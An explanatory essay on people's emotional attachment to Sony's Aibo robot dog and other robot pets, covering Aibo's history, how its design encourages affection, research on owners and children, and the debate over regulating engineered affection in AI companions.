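# Emotional attachment to robot pets such as Aibo, and the case for limiting engineered affection in AI companions

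## What is Aibo, and why does it matter to the debate about AI companions?

Aibo is a robot dog made by the Japanese electronics company Sony, which sold it from 1999 to 2006 and brought it back in a new form in 2018. It is about the size of a toy poodle and walks on four legs. It chases a pink ball and responds to petting, but does no useful work. The name combines "AI" with the "bo" in "robot", and *aibō* is also Japanese for a pal or partner.

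Sony intended Aibo to be a companion, and many buyers treated it as one. The Los Angeles Times described fan clubs around the world and owners who dressed their robots like babies (*Sony Is Pulling the Plug on Its 4-Legged Robot*, 2006). After Sony stopped repairing the older models in 2014, some owners held Buddhist memorial services (*kuyō*) for robots that no longer ran. Curators at the Museum of Modern Art in New York wrote on a 2025 gallery label that many owners mourned their broken Aibos as if they had "died".

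Regulators now pay attention to the same feelings, though mostly because of other products. China has new rules on AI services that simulate human personality and conversation, and Yang (2026), in *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI*, gives emotional dependence as one of the worries behind them. That worry centres on companion chatbots, which converse in language and which people use for an ongoing personal relationship. Aibo, by contrast, is a robot pet, a machine with a body that behaves like an animal and that people keep for company.

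The robot dog Aibo is a useful case for the debate about chatbots because it lacks fluent language, so fluent language can't explain whatever its owners came to feel for it. Its record also covers 27 years, including a launch, a cancellation and a revival, and so shows what happens to a bond after the company behind the robot changes its plans.

### From the first Aibo to the connected one

Two Sony engineers, Toshitada Doi and Masahiro Fujita, began work on Aibo in 1994. They chose a pet partly because speech recognition and computer vision made too many mistakes for a robot with a job to do, but a pet could mishear its owner and still be fun. Fujita thought these limits might even add to the appeal. *Entertainment Robot AIBO*, by Fujita, Kageyama and colleagues, calls the idea "Robot Entertainment" and dates the public prototype to 1997.

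The first model on sale, the ERS-110, cost 250,000 yen in Japan and $2,500 in the United States, and Sony took orders only over the internet, from 1 June 1999. The first batch was 5,000 robots, with 3,000 for Japan and 2,000 for the United States (Sony, 1999). Some accounts give the total as 3,000, which is only the Japanese share. The Japanese units sold out in 20 minutes. The American units took four days, according to Sony's announcement of the next model, the ERS-111, later that year.

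Sony then released cheaper and more varied models. The ERS-210 of late 2000 looked like a lion cub, understood about 50 words and cost 150,000 yen, according to Web Japan's *Sony's New Lion Robot* (2000). It became the most popular of the early models, with more than 65,000 sold. The ERS-31L, a brown robot with the face of a pug, followed in 2002 at $599. Sony (2002) announced that American customers could order it by calling the "AIBO Adoption Hot Line". The ERS-7 family arrived in 2003. Its last version, priced at about $2,000, could speak more than 1,000 English words and read the morning's headlines aloud (Sony, 2005), though it could not hold a conversation.

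In January 2006 Sony announced that it would stop producing Aibo by March. The company was cutting costs, and in a statement reproduced in Gizmodo's *Sony Confirms Robot Shutdown, QUALIA Axed?*, it promised to concentrate on electronics, games and entertainment "with an emphasis on profitability". It had sold about 150,000 Aibos worldwide, according to *Sony to stop producing AIBO, the robot dog* (2006), a report from the week of the announcement. Fortune (2017) says all of these were sold in Japan, which cannot be right, since two-fifths of the first batch went to the United States.

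Either way, it is a small number for a Sony product sold over seven years. Most buyers had chosen to spend between $600 and $2,500 on a robot with no practical use, so findings about early owners are mainly about enthusiasts. It is uncertain how far they apply to people who would never have bought one.

Sony revived Aibo on 11 January 2018 with the ERS-1000, a rounder, more puppy-like robot with small screens for eyes. It cost 198,000 yen, and The Japan Times (2018) reported that buyers also had to take a three-year cloud subscription for 90,000 yen. In the United States, a bundle with three years of the service cost $2,899. Sony sold 20,000 in the first six months, according to CP24's *Sony discontinues Japan sales of robot puppy 'aibo'* (2026), and by November 2026 the robot had sold out and gone out of production.

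The subscription matters more to the debate about AI companions than the new eyes. The 1999 robot stored its software and what it learned on a memory stick in its body. The 2018 robot uploads its daily experiences to Sony's servers, and Sony (2018) says the resulting "database of memories" forms each robot's personality. Sony warns in a footnote to the same announcement that network services may be "changed, interrupted or discontinued at any time". Owners of the old model needed Sony for spare parts, and owners of the new one also need it for part of what makes their robot distinct from other Aibos.

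### Other robot pets

Other well-known robot pets reach quite different people. Furby, a furry talking toy with big eyes and a beak, went on sale in 1998, a year before Aibo, and parents bought it for children. Paro is a robot baby seal for therapy, used mainly with people who have dementia. It costs about $6,000, so nursing homes and hospitals buy most of them. The Joy for All cats and dogs are simpler robots with the same purpose, and they cost about $120, so an older person living alone can afford one. Lovot, from the Japanese company Groove X, is closest to Aibo in price and purpose. It is a warm, wheeled robot that doesn't resemble any particular animal and approaches its owner for hugs.

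These products differ in who chooses them. Most Aibo and Lovot owners are adults who picked the robot for themselves and know what it is. Kyodo News' *Sony to end sales of aibo dog robot in Japan* (2026) mentions older people and people who cannot keep pets among Aibo's admirers. Staff usually choose Paro, and the person who strokes the seal may not be sure that it is a machine. A finding about Aibo and Lovot owners may well not hold for people given Paro.

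### Five terms

Writers on this subject often slide from one idea to a neighbouring one, so the words need fixing before the argument starts.

*Attachment* is a lasting emotional bond with a particular object or being. People who are attached to something want to be near it and are distressed when they lose it. Paul Wallingford, a Los Angeles businessman with four Aibos, told the Los Angeles Times in 2006 that "you do develop an attachment to them". He had started leaving his robots switched off much of the time so that they would be less likely to break.

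*Dependence* is reliance that a person cannot easily give up and that harms the person or gives someone else power over them. Attachment alone, such as missing a robot dog while on holiday, does not meet that definition. But if a company doubles the dog's subscription price, and an owner who is short of money pays because the dog would not be the same without the subscription, that owner is dependent and the company benefits.

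*Anthropomorphism* means attributing feelings, intentions or character to something that is not human. Yang describes Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher in the Chinese city of Changchun, who asks her smart speaker about the weather and murmurs "Thank you" when it answers. Thanking something makes sense only if it meant to help. But Chen may not believe the speaker did, just as plenty of people swear at printers without thinking that printers have motives.

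In a *one-sided bond*, a person is attached to a machine that feels nothing in return. Some owners who can no longer keep an Aibo donate it to Sony, which repairs it and places it in a hospital or similar institution. In ABC News' *Sony's dog robot can't do chores but offers companionship* (2026), Yoshiyuki Katsuno, the Sony official in charge, compares the owners' feelings to sending off their own child, though the robot does not miss them.

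*Engineered affection* refers to product features designed to make users feel fond of the product or loved by it. A rounded, puppyish body is meant to encourage fondness. "If you want some emotional attachment, you want a cute shape," Jerry Wang, who chairs an American robot company, told ABC News. A robot that comes to the door when its owner gets home is meant to make the owner feel loved. The first Aibo could already do this, according to Kids Web Japan's *Robotic Dog Expresses Joy, Sorrow* (1999). The term is neutral and applies to a teddy bear's face too.

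### The argument for limits

With these terms in place, the case for regulating AI companions, as it applies to robot pets, runs as follows:

1. People form emotional bonds with machines, even simple ones.
2. Makers can produce such bonds deliberately, through design.
3. The bonds make people dependent on the machine or on its maker.
4. Therefore rules should limit the design features that produce them.

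Hardly anyone denies outright that people bond with simple machines, but people disagree about what kind of bond it is. A memorial service for a robot could express grief much like the grief for a dog, or it could be a less personal farewell, since Japanese Buddhists hold the same rite for worn-out needles and old dolls.

Makers of robot pets readily claim that they can create an emotional bond by design. In *Entertainment Robot "aibo" Announced* (2017), Sony promised a robot that "shows its love for its owners" and a bond "that only deepens as time goes on". Mike Fasulo, then the head of Sony's North American electronics business, called the robot "designed to connect with its owners on an emotional level". But advertising is weak evidence that a design works. A sceptic can point out that people grow fond of old cars, which nobody designed to inspire affection, and that many Aibo buyers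 were already looking for something to love.

The step from bonds to dependence is the most disputed part, and it contains two claims that need separate evidence. Dependence on the machine would show in the owner's life, for instance if they stopped seeing friends because the robot was easier company. Dependence on the maker is a commercial matter of parts, servers and prices, and it could trap even an owner with a good social life. Defenders of robot pets reject at least the first claim and often argue the reverse. Katsuno says that Aibo gets people talking to each other, although he has a product to defend. ABC News mentions no such stake for Manabu Komori, an ear, nose and throat doctor at a hospital near Tokyo that keeps an Aibo. He says that reluctant children let him examine them because of the robot.

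Someone could accept everything up to that point and still reject the conclusion. If the problem is that companies abandon products people love, requiring companies to keep repairing them might do more good than limiting how lovable they can be. And if the bonds comfort lonely people, restrictions have a drawback that the four steps leave out. A therapist interviewed for TechRadar's *'No wonder people are turning to it'* raised that objection to China's crackdown on AI companions, warning that a ban could make loneliness worse.

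## How is a robot dog designed to win affection?

Sony's engineers wanted Aibo to have *seimeikan*, a "sense of life". In *Toward an Affective Sense of Life*, the anthropologists White and Katsuno (2021) explain that the robot had to move like an animal, surprise people and be fun to play with. In 2020, after the first Aibo was discontinued, Yoshihide Fujimoto of Sony still said that a sense of life is what lets a robot join a family.

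The engineers also rewrote the "three laws of robotics" from Isaac Asimov's 1940s science fiction. Asimov's robots must not harm people, must obey them, and must protect themselves, in that order of priority. Sony's engineers kept the law against harm and replaced the other two. Their second law required Aibo to "attend to and love its owners", and their third required it to put up with an owner's "sloppy talk" but sometimes to say "nasty things" in return. White and Katsuno take this wording from Kubo's *Technology as Mediation* (2010), a study of how engineers built Aibo and how owners lived with it. The earliest Aibos could not speak, so in practice the "nasty things" were something like a growl, a red light or a refusal.

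The laws no longer included obedience, which suited a robot that would often mishear its owner. When customers asked for speech recognition, Sony added it to the ERS-210 but had the robot answer with sounds that copied the loudness and pitch of the owner's voice instead of words. Fujita and colleagues say they chose this so that people would not expect the robot to understand too much. The current Aibo still doesn't always obey. Robots Around the House's *The Mechanism Behind the Robot "aibo" That Heals Loneliness* compares it to a *tsundere*, a Japanese term for a character who alternates between coldness and affection.

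Sony's engineers also considered making Aibo mortal, and decided that death was a bad idea in an entertainment robot.

### Drives, emotions and growing up

Aibo's behaviour starts from a few built-in drives, which Sony calls instincts. Sony's manual for the ERS-7, the last of the early models, lists five: love, search, movement, recharge and sleep. The "love instinct" is a desire to communicate with people, and the "recharge instinct" sends the robot looking for electricity. The list varied from model to model. In *The March of the Robot Dogs*, the philosopher Sparrow (2002) lists movement, fear, recharge and search, based on earlier publicity.

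Aibo also displays six emotions. Arkin, in *Moving Up the Food Chain*, names them as happiness, anger, sadness, fear, surprise and disgust, a set that comes from the psychologist Paul Ekman's work on facial expressions. Arkin is a roboticist who worked with Sony on a model of dog behaviour for Aibo. In his account, the software boils the robot's internal state down to three scores, and each emotion occupies a region of the space that the scores define:

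- Pleasantness is high as long as internal variables such as "hunger" stay within a set range.
- Arousal follows the time of day and jumps when something unexpected happens.
- Confidence depends on how certainly the software has recognised what is in front of it.

The emotion and the latest sensor readings then determine what the robot does next. The Aibo sold in shops may have differed in detail. Arkin acknowledges that the robot's version of emotion has "relatively little complexity", as it amounts to a set of variables that the software keeps updating.

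The robot also appears to grow up, in four stages from infancy to adulthood. The first Aibo's behaviour depended partly on its owner's praise and scolding, so two initially identical robots would come to act differently. It used reinforcement learning, in which rewarded actions become more likely. According to Sony's *aibo's growth and change*, the current model takes about three years to mature, and its development depends on how the owner treats it. This growth is a software setting, and owners of early models could buy a memory card that made their robot an adult immediately. The ERS-7 arrived as an adult unless its owner chose to start with a puppy.

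Fujita and colleagues were open about the purpose of these features. They list a large stock of movements, an element of chance in how one behaviour follows another, the model of instincts and emotions, learning, and growth. They write that together these give users the impression that the robot has instincts and emotions, and encourage users to empathise with it. This is better evidence of intent than an advertisement, because Sony's engineers wrote it for other engineers.

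Sparrow quotes advertising that calls Aibo "a true companion with real emotions and instincts" and "a friend for life". He found those lines on a robot bookseller's website and treats them as Sony's promotional material, so the exact words may not be Sony's. But Sony made much the same promises in its 2004 *AIBO Brochure*, where it writes of its "very conscious ambition" to create intelligent companions and says that Aibo "will become, in fact, your best friend". Sparrow doubted that the design team believed any of it, and suspected that most buyers thought they were getting "a cool toy". His moral objection that such products deceive people does not depend on how many people believed the slogans.

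### What happens when the owner comes home

*aibo ERS-1000 Interaction Development* (2018), a slide presentation by a Sony engineer, divides the space around the current Aibo into three zones. Within five metres, the robot's cameras, microphones and motion detector pick up that somebody is there. Within three metres, the robot tries to close the distance between itself and the person, and responds to calls such as "come here". Within a metre and a half, it can recognise its owner's face and expression and respond to what they say.

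A drive determines what the robot does with this information. Sony's *aibo's desires and emotions*, an online guide for owners, lists a "desire for your affection", which makes the robot come over, try to play, or whimper when left alone. So Aibo walks up to the owner, who strokes its head. A touch sensor registers the stroke, and the sensor on its back can also distinguish a stroke from a slap. The software then shifts the robot's mood towards delight, which it shows with its eyes and tail. To the owner, the dog seems glad they are home, so they stroke it again.

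Sony also tries to shape how the owner responds. "When aibo comes to you, pet it gently or talk to it," it advises in the guide. The software records which actions led to petting, praise or a smile, so that the robot can repeat them. At the 2017 launch, Sony promised that when Aibo "feels loved, it will display even more love and affection in return". The owner's affection therefore makes the robot behave more affectionately, which gives the owner more reason to show affection.

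A robot dog can start to win affection in a single demonstration. In *What Do Dogs Think of Robot Dogs?*, the journalist Kenneally (2003) describes visiting Sony's laboratory in Paris, where a researcher rolled a red ball in front of an early Aibo. The robot followed the ball with its head, wagged its tail and pushed the ball with a paw. Kenneally knew that a processor was coordinating a repertoire of 1,000 moves, and she could hear the joints grinding, but she still included "Good, AIBO, good!" in her account of the scene.

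### What the 2018 model added

Sony's designers started with the idea of vitality for the new Aibo and agreed that it should be "an object of affection", according to Good Design Award's *aibo Entertainment Robot* (2018). The robot moves along 22 axes, compared with 18 for the 1999 model, and its screen eyes can blink.

Sony presented face recognition as something that earlier versions lacked, although the 2004 brochure had already promised that Aibo would know its owner's face and voice. Ulanoff reports in *I've been testing Sony Aibo for 25 years* that the new robot can learn about 100 faces, and Sony tells owners that it will act differently depending on whether it likes the person. People can therefore be the robot's favourite, which is more flattering than being recognised. A camera on its lower back also helps it map the home so that it can find its charger and return to places where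 it has met people.

The larger change was that Sony moved the robot's memories to its servers. Izumi Kawanishi, who ran Sony's robotics business, said in 2018 that the "essence" of the new Aibo is there. Sony backs up each robot's data, and at the launch it planned a service that would copy the data into a new body if an accident destroyed the old one. With owners' permission, it also pools what many Aibos have learned so that each can use the others' experience.

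### Why the design works on people

Psychologists have tested most of Aibo's appealing features separately, usually on something other than Aibo and usually in a single short session.

Movement alone can make a simple shape seem alive, and can even make a triangle seem like a bully. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a rectangle and asked them to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living beings. A moving machine that also has four legs and a tail should therefore easily seem like a dog.

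Some machines, such as the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, move by themselves without winning much affection. Researchers in Switzerland compared 250 posts from each of three online forums, about Aibo, the Roomba and the iPad. They divided the posts into segments, discarded the irrelevant ones, and searched the remaining 1,208 for anthropomorphic language, such as giving the device a name, a gender, feelings or a place in the family. They found it in 56.6% of the Aibo segments, 11.7% of the Roomba segments and 2.2% of the iPad segments. Even in posts about technical problems, nearly half of the Aibo segments contained such language.

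The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers counted segments rather than people, so a few talkative owners could have influenced the result. Forums also develop their own ways of talking, and Sony had already given Aibo owners a vocabulary of instincts and adoption. Somebody who mentions Aibo's "ears" may only be naming a part. Still, the gap is too wide for these problems to explain easily. It suggests that a robot's purpose matters as well as how it moves, since Aibo's only purpose is to interact with people, while the Roomba works best when nobody is in the way.

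Interaction has an effect separate from appearance. In *Whose Gaze Will Infants Follow?* (1998), Susan Johnson, Virginia Slaughter and Susan Carey showed one-year-olds an unfamiliar furry object. When it beeped and flashed in response to what the baby did, the babies looked where it turned, much as they would with a person, even if it had no face. They did not do this when the object had no face and its beeps and flashes were unrelated to the baby's behaviour. This is evidence that responsiveness makes an object seem like an agent, but not that it makes people fond of the object.

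A robot that always responded in the same way would soon seem mechanical, so disobedience helps. Adam Waytz, Carey Morewedge, Nicholas Epley and colleagues found in *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (2010) that people attributed more of a mind to gadgets that seemed unpredictable. Their explanation is that people make sense of hard-to-predict behaviour by thinking of the thing as having intentions. If they are right, the disobedience in Sony's third law would help a robot dog seem to have a mind.

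The evidence on infant-like looks is strong, but it comes mostly from pictures of babies. In *Baby Schema in Infant Faces Induces Cuteness Perception and Motivation for Caretaking in Adults*, Melanie Glocker and colleagues (2009) altered photographs of babies to make their faces rounder, with bigger eyes and higher foreheads, or the reverse. The 122 students who rated them found the more babyish faces cuter and felt more inclined to look after those babies. The 2018 Aibo has a similarly rounded head and large eyes. The 1999 robot is less babyish, and Sparrow thought that its moulded plastic and mechanical gait left "little room for the illusion that it is alive". People became attached to it anyway, so a baby face can't be essential.

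Touching a robot pet seems to comfort people, but it is less clear that touch makes them bond with it. In *Touching the Social Robot PARO Reduces Pain Perception and Salivary Oxytocin Levels* (2020), Nirit Geva, Florina Uzefovsky and Shelly Levy-Tzedek gave about 80 young adults mildly painful stimuli. Stroking Paro, the robot seal, reduced the pain they reported, but their levels of oxytocin, a hormone that researchers often associate with bonding, also fell. Ulanoff writes that his wife had no interest in the 2018 Aibo at first, but ended up spending many evenings with it in her lap, absent-mindedly stroking its plastic back.

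Finally, a robot can be designed to need care. Breazeal (1998) designed a robot with drives that a person had to satisfy, as a caretaker does for an infant, and its facial expressions showed the person what it needed. That work didn't test whether people grow attached. The most relevant experiment, *Can a Robot Be Perceived as a Developing Creature?* (2005) by Kwan Min Lee, Namkee Park and Hayeon Song, had 40 people interact with an Aibo over a month. Some had a robot that developed over the month, and others had one that was fully mature from the start. People with the developing Aibo found it more lifelike and responded to it more socially. The experiment lasted far longer than most of its kind, but the sample was small and it tested growth rather than neediness, so it can't show that people love Aibo because it needs them.

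In *Improvement in human-robot relation through lifelike learning ability*, Tanaka and Oka (2006) wrote that people soon tired of the pet robots of the day, and blamed the robots' lack of lifelike learning. They tried to fix this with an Aibo that people could train like a dog to sit or shake hands. If a robot's novelty can fade that quickly, a warm reaction in the first half-hour is a poor guide to whether a bond will form.

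### Harming a robot or switching it off

Some researchers study people's feelings about robots by mistreating a robot or asking people to mistreat one. For *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot* (2013), Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues showed 41 people videos of Pleo, a toy robot dinosaur, with a person treating it kindly in one and tormenting it in another. The cruel video made viewers more physiologically aroused, left them feeling worse, and made them pity the robot. In a follow-up brain-imaging study, 14 people responded similarly to a human and a robot receiving affection, but showed more concern for the human when either was abused.

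People are not always so tender when asked to do the harm themselves. In *Robot Abuse*, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues (2005) repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment with a small robot in place of the human victim. Milgram had told people to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks, and 65% went to the maximum in his best-known version. All 20 of Bartneck's participants went to the maximum with the robot, despite its protests. In *Empathic Concern and the Effect of Stories in Human-Robot Interaction*, Kate Darling, Palash Nandy and Cynthia Breazeal (2015) asked people to hit a tiny insect-like robot with a mallet. People who scored high on empathic concern, a tendency to feel for others in trouble, hesitated longer. The link was stronger when the experimenters had given the robot a backstory. Aibo owners develop their own stories about their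 robots over several years.

In experiments, people also hesitated to switch a robot off. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give Me Your Answer Do!* (2007), Bartneck and colleagues had people play a game with a robot cat and then turn it off while it begged them not to. People took 34.5 seconds on average to switch off a robot that had been clever and agreeable, and 11.8 seconds for one that had been neither. Aike Horstmann and colleagues (2018) ran a similar experiment with 85 people and a small humanoid robot. The robot begged 43 of them to leave it on. Thirteen of those 43 refused to switch it off, and the other 30 took about twice as long as people who had heard no plea.

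One of Horstmann's results counts against reading the delay as affection. People hesitated longest when a robot that had behaved like a machine suddenly begged, yet they liked the machine-like robot less. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the plea clashed with the impression people had already formed. These people may have been more confused than fond. Aibo also makes no spoken plea when its owner goes to switch it off. None of the people in these harm and switching-off experiments owned the robot or had lived with it, so their reactions are evidence of quick sympathy, not attachment.

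## How attached do owners become, and what do they believe about the robot?

Researchers have studied owners mostly by reading their online posts and interviewing small groups. The more controlled studies involve children, who usually met Aibo for the first time in the experiment, whereas owners have had months or years to grow fond of their robots or bored with them.

### What owners wrote to each other

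*Hardware companions?* (Friedman, Kahn and Hagman, 2003) analysed 6,438 posts from online Aibo forums. *Robotic Pets in Human Lives* (Melson, Kahn and colleagues, 2009) reports that the posts came from 182 adult owners, which works out at about 35 each. More than 3,000 of the posts dealt with the owner's relationship to the robot.

Friedman and her co-authors sorted the owners' statements by how they described Aibo. Three-quarters of the owners wrote about it as technology. About half (49%) described it as lifelike, though mentioning its "eyes" or comparing it with a real dog was enough to count. Some 60% attributed mental states to it, such as feelings or intentions, and 59% treated it as a social partner, for example by talking to it or counting it as family.

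These figures add up to far more than 100% because one person could write in several of these ways, sometimes in the same post. *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) quotes an owner who was "fascinated by the technology" at first but came to care about the robot, Spaz, "as a pal". This owner told Spaz "I love you" all the time and thought of him as part of the family, but also wrote, "I dunno about how strong my emotional attachment to him is".

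Far fewer owners gave Aibo moral standing, meaning that how people treat it matters for its own sake. Kahn and colleagues put the figure at 12%, though they describe it as a share of posts and the other figures as shares of forum members. The category was broad, including statements that Aibo had rights, deserved respect or care, or could be blamed for what it did. So most people who called the robot a friend or family member apparently didn't write that anyone owed it anything.

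That evidence is weaker than it seems, because Friedman's team read what people chose to write and did not ask them questions. Owners of real dogs don't often post that their dogs have rights either. The higher figures have the same problem, since someone who writes that Aibo is "sulking" may believe it has moods or may be joking with people who will understand.

The bigger problem is that owners who soon lost interest in Aibo had little reason to post on a forum about it. Fifty-nine percent of 182 people is about 107, and Sony eventually sold about 150,000 of the robots. The study is good evidence that some adults talked about a robot dog as both a companion and a machine, but it can't show how common they were among buyers. It also didn't test attachment directly, since nobody measured whether these owners missed their robots when apart from them.

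### Preschoolers with Aibo and a stuffed dog

In *Robotic Pets in the Lives of Preschool Children*, Kahn, Friedman and colleagues gave 80 children, aged from nearly three to just over six, an Aibo and a plush dog of about the same size. Each session lasted about 45 minutes. The children played with each dog for two or three minutes, then kept playing while an interviewer asked questions.

Some children were asked about biology and the mind, such as whether Aibo would eat a dog biscuit or could feel happy. Others were asked about friendship and morality, such as "Can Aibo be your friend?" and whether it was OK to hit it. All of them were asked whether each dog was alive and could die.

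The children's answers were much the same for Aibo and the stuffed dog. On average, 25% attributed life to Aibo and 20% to the stuffed dog, while 66% attributed mental states to Aibo and 64% to the stuffed dog. The stuffed dog scored slightly higher than Aibo on friendship (82% to 76%) and moral standing (67% to 63%). The interviews alone gave no evidence that Sony's engineering affected how children thought about the robot.

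But the researchers also filmed the children and counted what they did:

| Behaviour | With Aibo | With the stuffed dog |
|---|---|---|
| Showing affection, such as petting, kissing or hugging | 294 | 310 |
| Trying to get a response, such as offering a ball and saying "Kick it!" | 683 | 180 |
| Exploring it | 221 | 150 |
| Flinching or being wary | 143 | 1 |
| Rough treatment, such as hitting or throwing | 39 | 184 |
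| Making it move or "speak" | 20 | 207 |

Kahn and colleagues argue that the children treated the two dogs too differently to have simply been playing the same game of make-believe with both. They interpret the flinching as a sign that children thought Aibo, like a live dog, might be a threat.

Some of this has more ordinary explanations. A four-year-old who jumps when a machine suddenly stands up has noticed that it moves, but need not think it is alive. Telling Aibo to kick a ball makes sense because Aibo does kick balls. A plush dog is also nicer to throw than a hard robot. The children clearly believed, correctly, that Aibo could act and respond.

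How often the children showed affection matters most for the debate about engineered affection, and Aibo had no advantage there. Children petted and hugged the robot, which cost $1,000 or more, about as often as a soft toy. The features that made Aibo more interesting to small children didn't immediately make it more lovable. This doesn't show that Sony's design fails over months, because the toy was softer and 45 minutes is too short for a bond to form.

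Children made the stuffed dog move or speak ten times as often as they did Aibo, presumably because the robot did those things by itself. Friedman told the University of Washington, where she worked, that children have a "rich fantasy life" with stuffed animals, but that Aibo's responses might confuse them about what is real.

### Older children with Aibo and a living dog

A living dog is a harder comparison for a robot than a stuffed toy. In *Children's behavior toward and understanding of robotic and living dogs*, Melson, Kahn and colleagues compared Aibo with an Australian Shepherd. According to Jarrett's *What do children make of robot dogs?* (2009), the 72 children were aged 7 to 15 and spent 45 minutes with each dog.

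The children stayed closer to the living dog than to Aibo and touched it more. More of them also said that the living dog had feelings, could be a friend and deserved moral consideration. They were more likely to prod Aibo and pick it up, as they would an object, though nearly half petted it gently at least once.

Still, in an experiment with both Aibo and a real dog, more than 60% of the children said that Aibo had mental states, could be a social companion and had moral standing. They were as likely to give commands to Aibo as to the dog, and no more likely to say that hitting Aibo was OK.

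Surprisingly, almost as many children granted moral standing to Aibo (76%) as to the living dog (86%). The figure for Aibo in the forums was only 12%, probably in part because the children were asked about moral standing, while forum members would have had to raise the subject themselves.

The questions were also flawed. One was whether it would be OK to throw Aibo in the garbage if you no longer liked it, and the researchers counted "not OK" as a sign that the child believed Aibo had moral standing. Kahn and Brian Gill, who both worked on the dog study, later admitted in the Robovie paper, written with other colleagues, that a child might say the same about an expensive computer because throwing it away would be wasteful.

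For that paper they designed a better test, using a talking humanoid robot, Robovie, that a hidden operator controlled. An experimenter put Robovie in a closet while it protested that it was scared. The researchers then asked 90 children whether this was all right, why, and whether it would be all right to do the same to a person or a broom. Most of the children thought Robovie had feelings. They generally thought it was wrong to harm it psychologically but all right to buy and sell it. Robovie could object in words, so the result doesn't carry over to a robot dog. But it does show that children can grant a robot some kinds of moral protection and refuse it others, a distinction that is lost in a single percentage for "moral standing".

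In the Aibo experiment, older children saw the robot as less real, and in the Robovie experiment, 15-year-olds were less likely than younger children to think the robot had a mind. Bartlett, Estivill-Castro and Seymon (2004), in *Dogs or Robots*, found that adults considered Aibo more like a machine than a dog, while children saw it as closer to a dog even after the researchers had explained what makes something a robot. Children's beliefs about Aibo are therefore a poor guide to what adult buyers believe.

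### Owners in Japan

Anthropologists have followed Japanese owners for longer than any of these experiments lasted. Kubo found that owners' reasons for liking Aibo gradually became profoundly different from what the engineers had expected. Owners connected the robot's movements with things that already had meaning in their homes. Kubo's later article, *Plastic Comparison*, describes how people understood Aibo by comparing it to an advanced machine, a pet, a computer game and a member of the family.

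This complicates the claim that makers can produce emotional bonds by design. Sony made a robot that was easy to become fond of, but owners developed much of the attachment themselves, in ways Sony hadn't planned. If a regulator banned one feature, such as a whimper, owners might still love the robot for something else.

Some writers attribute Japanese owners' attachment to religion. The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson gives Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, as the main reason Japanese people tend to see robots as benign living things. That may help explain why so many of Aibo's buyers were Japanese. But it can't fully explain attachment, because Paul Wallingford in Los Angeles and the owner of Spaz talked about their robots in much the same way as Japanese owners do.

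Miyazawa and Yoshie (2026), in *Emotional Engagement and Well-Being in Japanese Households Through Aibo*, interviewed five people who had lived with the current model for more than a year. These owners felt that the robot needed them and responded to their care. When it wandered off or stopped as if thinking, they saw a sign of individuality. Some had named it after a pet that had died. Owners felt a temporary sense of loss while their robots were away for repair, which they compared to "hospitalization".

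That sense of loss is closer to attachment, as defined earlier, than anything in the forum study or the experiments with children. But the sample was only five people, whom the researchers found through social media communities and personal contacts. The researchers also went to an "aibo café" event where owners exchanged business cards for their robots, and owners who do that are not typical customers.

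Kamino, a researcher who visited robot owners' homes, cafés and conventions in Japan, told Tech Briefs in *People not design features make a robot social* that owners like these have "rich friend connections", some made through their robots, although people sometimes portray them as isolated or eccentric. They meet for coffee and hold birthday parties for the robots. The companies encourage this by sponsoring events, so some of what looks like spontaneous enthusiasm is also marketing.

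One couple told Kamino they had chosen a robot over a living pet because it involved less "emotional risk". They had also planned for the robot's future care, which suggests they still expected some risk. Other buyers have less choice. *Investigation on people living with Paro at home* surveyed 85 owners of the robot seal. Most were women who had kept pets before but couldn't keep one now, so their alternative to a robot was probably no pet at all.

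### Students living with newer robots

Most of these owners had chosen their robot, but the participants in Li and Xu's *Reflecting, Evoking, and Reshaping Connection* (2026) were given one. Twenty American students aged 18 to 25 lived for a week with Eilik, a desktop robot about five inches tall with a screen for a face. Eilik swivels, moves its arms, says a few short phrases and switches between neutral, happy, angry and upset. The students wrote diary entries on three of the days and gave an interview at the end.

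Most of them lost interest as Eilik became predictable, and a few forgot it was there. One student complained that it became a "blank slate" whenever she restarted it, so her affection would never make it happier to see her. This fits Tanaka and Oka's view that people tire of robots that don't learn in a lifelike way, and may explain why Sony put so much work into Aibo's growth and memory.

Even so, Eilik affected some of the students emotionally. One said its frustrated expression awakened her "motherly instinct", although she knew the expression was artificial. Another found its lifelike manner comforting when she was lonely. Others liked it because it had no feelings, so they could vent their frustrations at it without hurting anyone.

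Some students also enjoyed Eilik more in company, partly as something to share with friends. One had become a little bored with it, but other people's reactions made it fun again when she took it to classes and to her boyfriend's apartment. Another renamed it "Rick" because she and a friend thought it looked like their friend Richie when it raised its arms.

The study provides little evidence about long-term attachment. It lasted only a week, and the students received a $40 gift card for taking part and knew they would have to return the robot. Eilik is also much simpler than Aibo. The study is still useful because the students weren't already enthusiasts. Most of them got bored within days.

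Students responded more warmly to Jibo, a tabletop robot that talks. In *A Robotic Positive Psychology Coach to Improve College Students' Wellbeing* (2020), researchers placed one in students' rooms, where it led exercises in positive psychology. In interviews afterwards, 22 of 35 students said they appreciated its company and would want to talk to it even if it couldn't converse like a human. One greeted it when coming home. Twelve were uncomfortable with its cameras and microphones or with how it turned towards sounds and movement, and one called it "a little intrusive at times". Because Jibo talks, these findings may not fully apply to robot pets, and liking a robot's company during a study is much weaker than being attached to it.

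Findings on other robots are just as mixed. Li and Xu cite a long-term study of Pleo, a toy dinosaur, in which it failed to become a companion because it could do less than people expected. They also cite research on bloggers who bonded with their Pleos by making up and acting out stories about them.

### How many buyers become attached?

There seems to be no survey of what share of robot-pet buyers become attached or what share lose interest. Any estimate of how much good or harm these robots do depends on these figures.

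Existing surveys mostly reach owners who kept their robots. *Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Development for Social Robots*, a doctoral thesis, surveyed 78 Aibo owners recruited online from an active community. Many had kept their robots for years after Sony discontinued them. People who had sold their Aibo or forgotten about it were unlikely to be in that community. One trial did measure attachment to Aibo among nursing-home residents, who hadn't bought the robot.

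Sales figures don't show much about how attached owners become. Some people bought Aibo as a gadget or to program it, and the early models have a second-hand market, so some owners were willing to part with theirs. For the current model, Sony could probably use its server data to show how many people still use theirs after a year or two. A robot that nobody has switched on for six months would be decent evidence against attachment, though frequent use wouldn't prove it.

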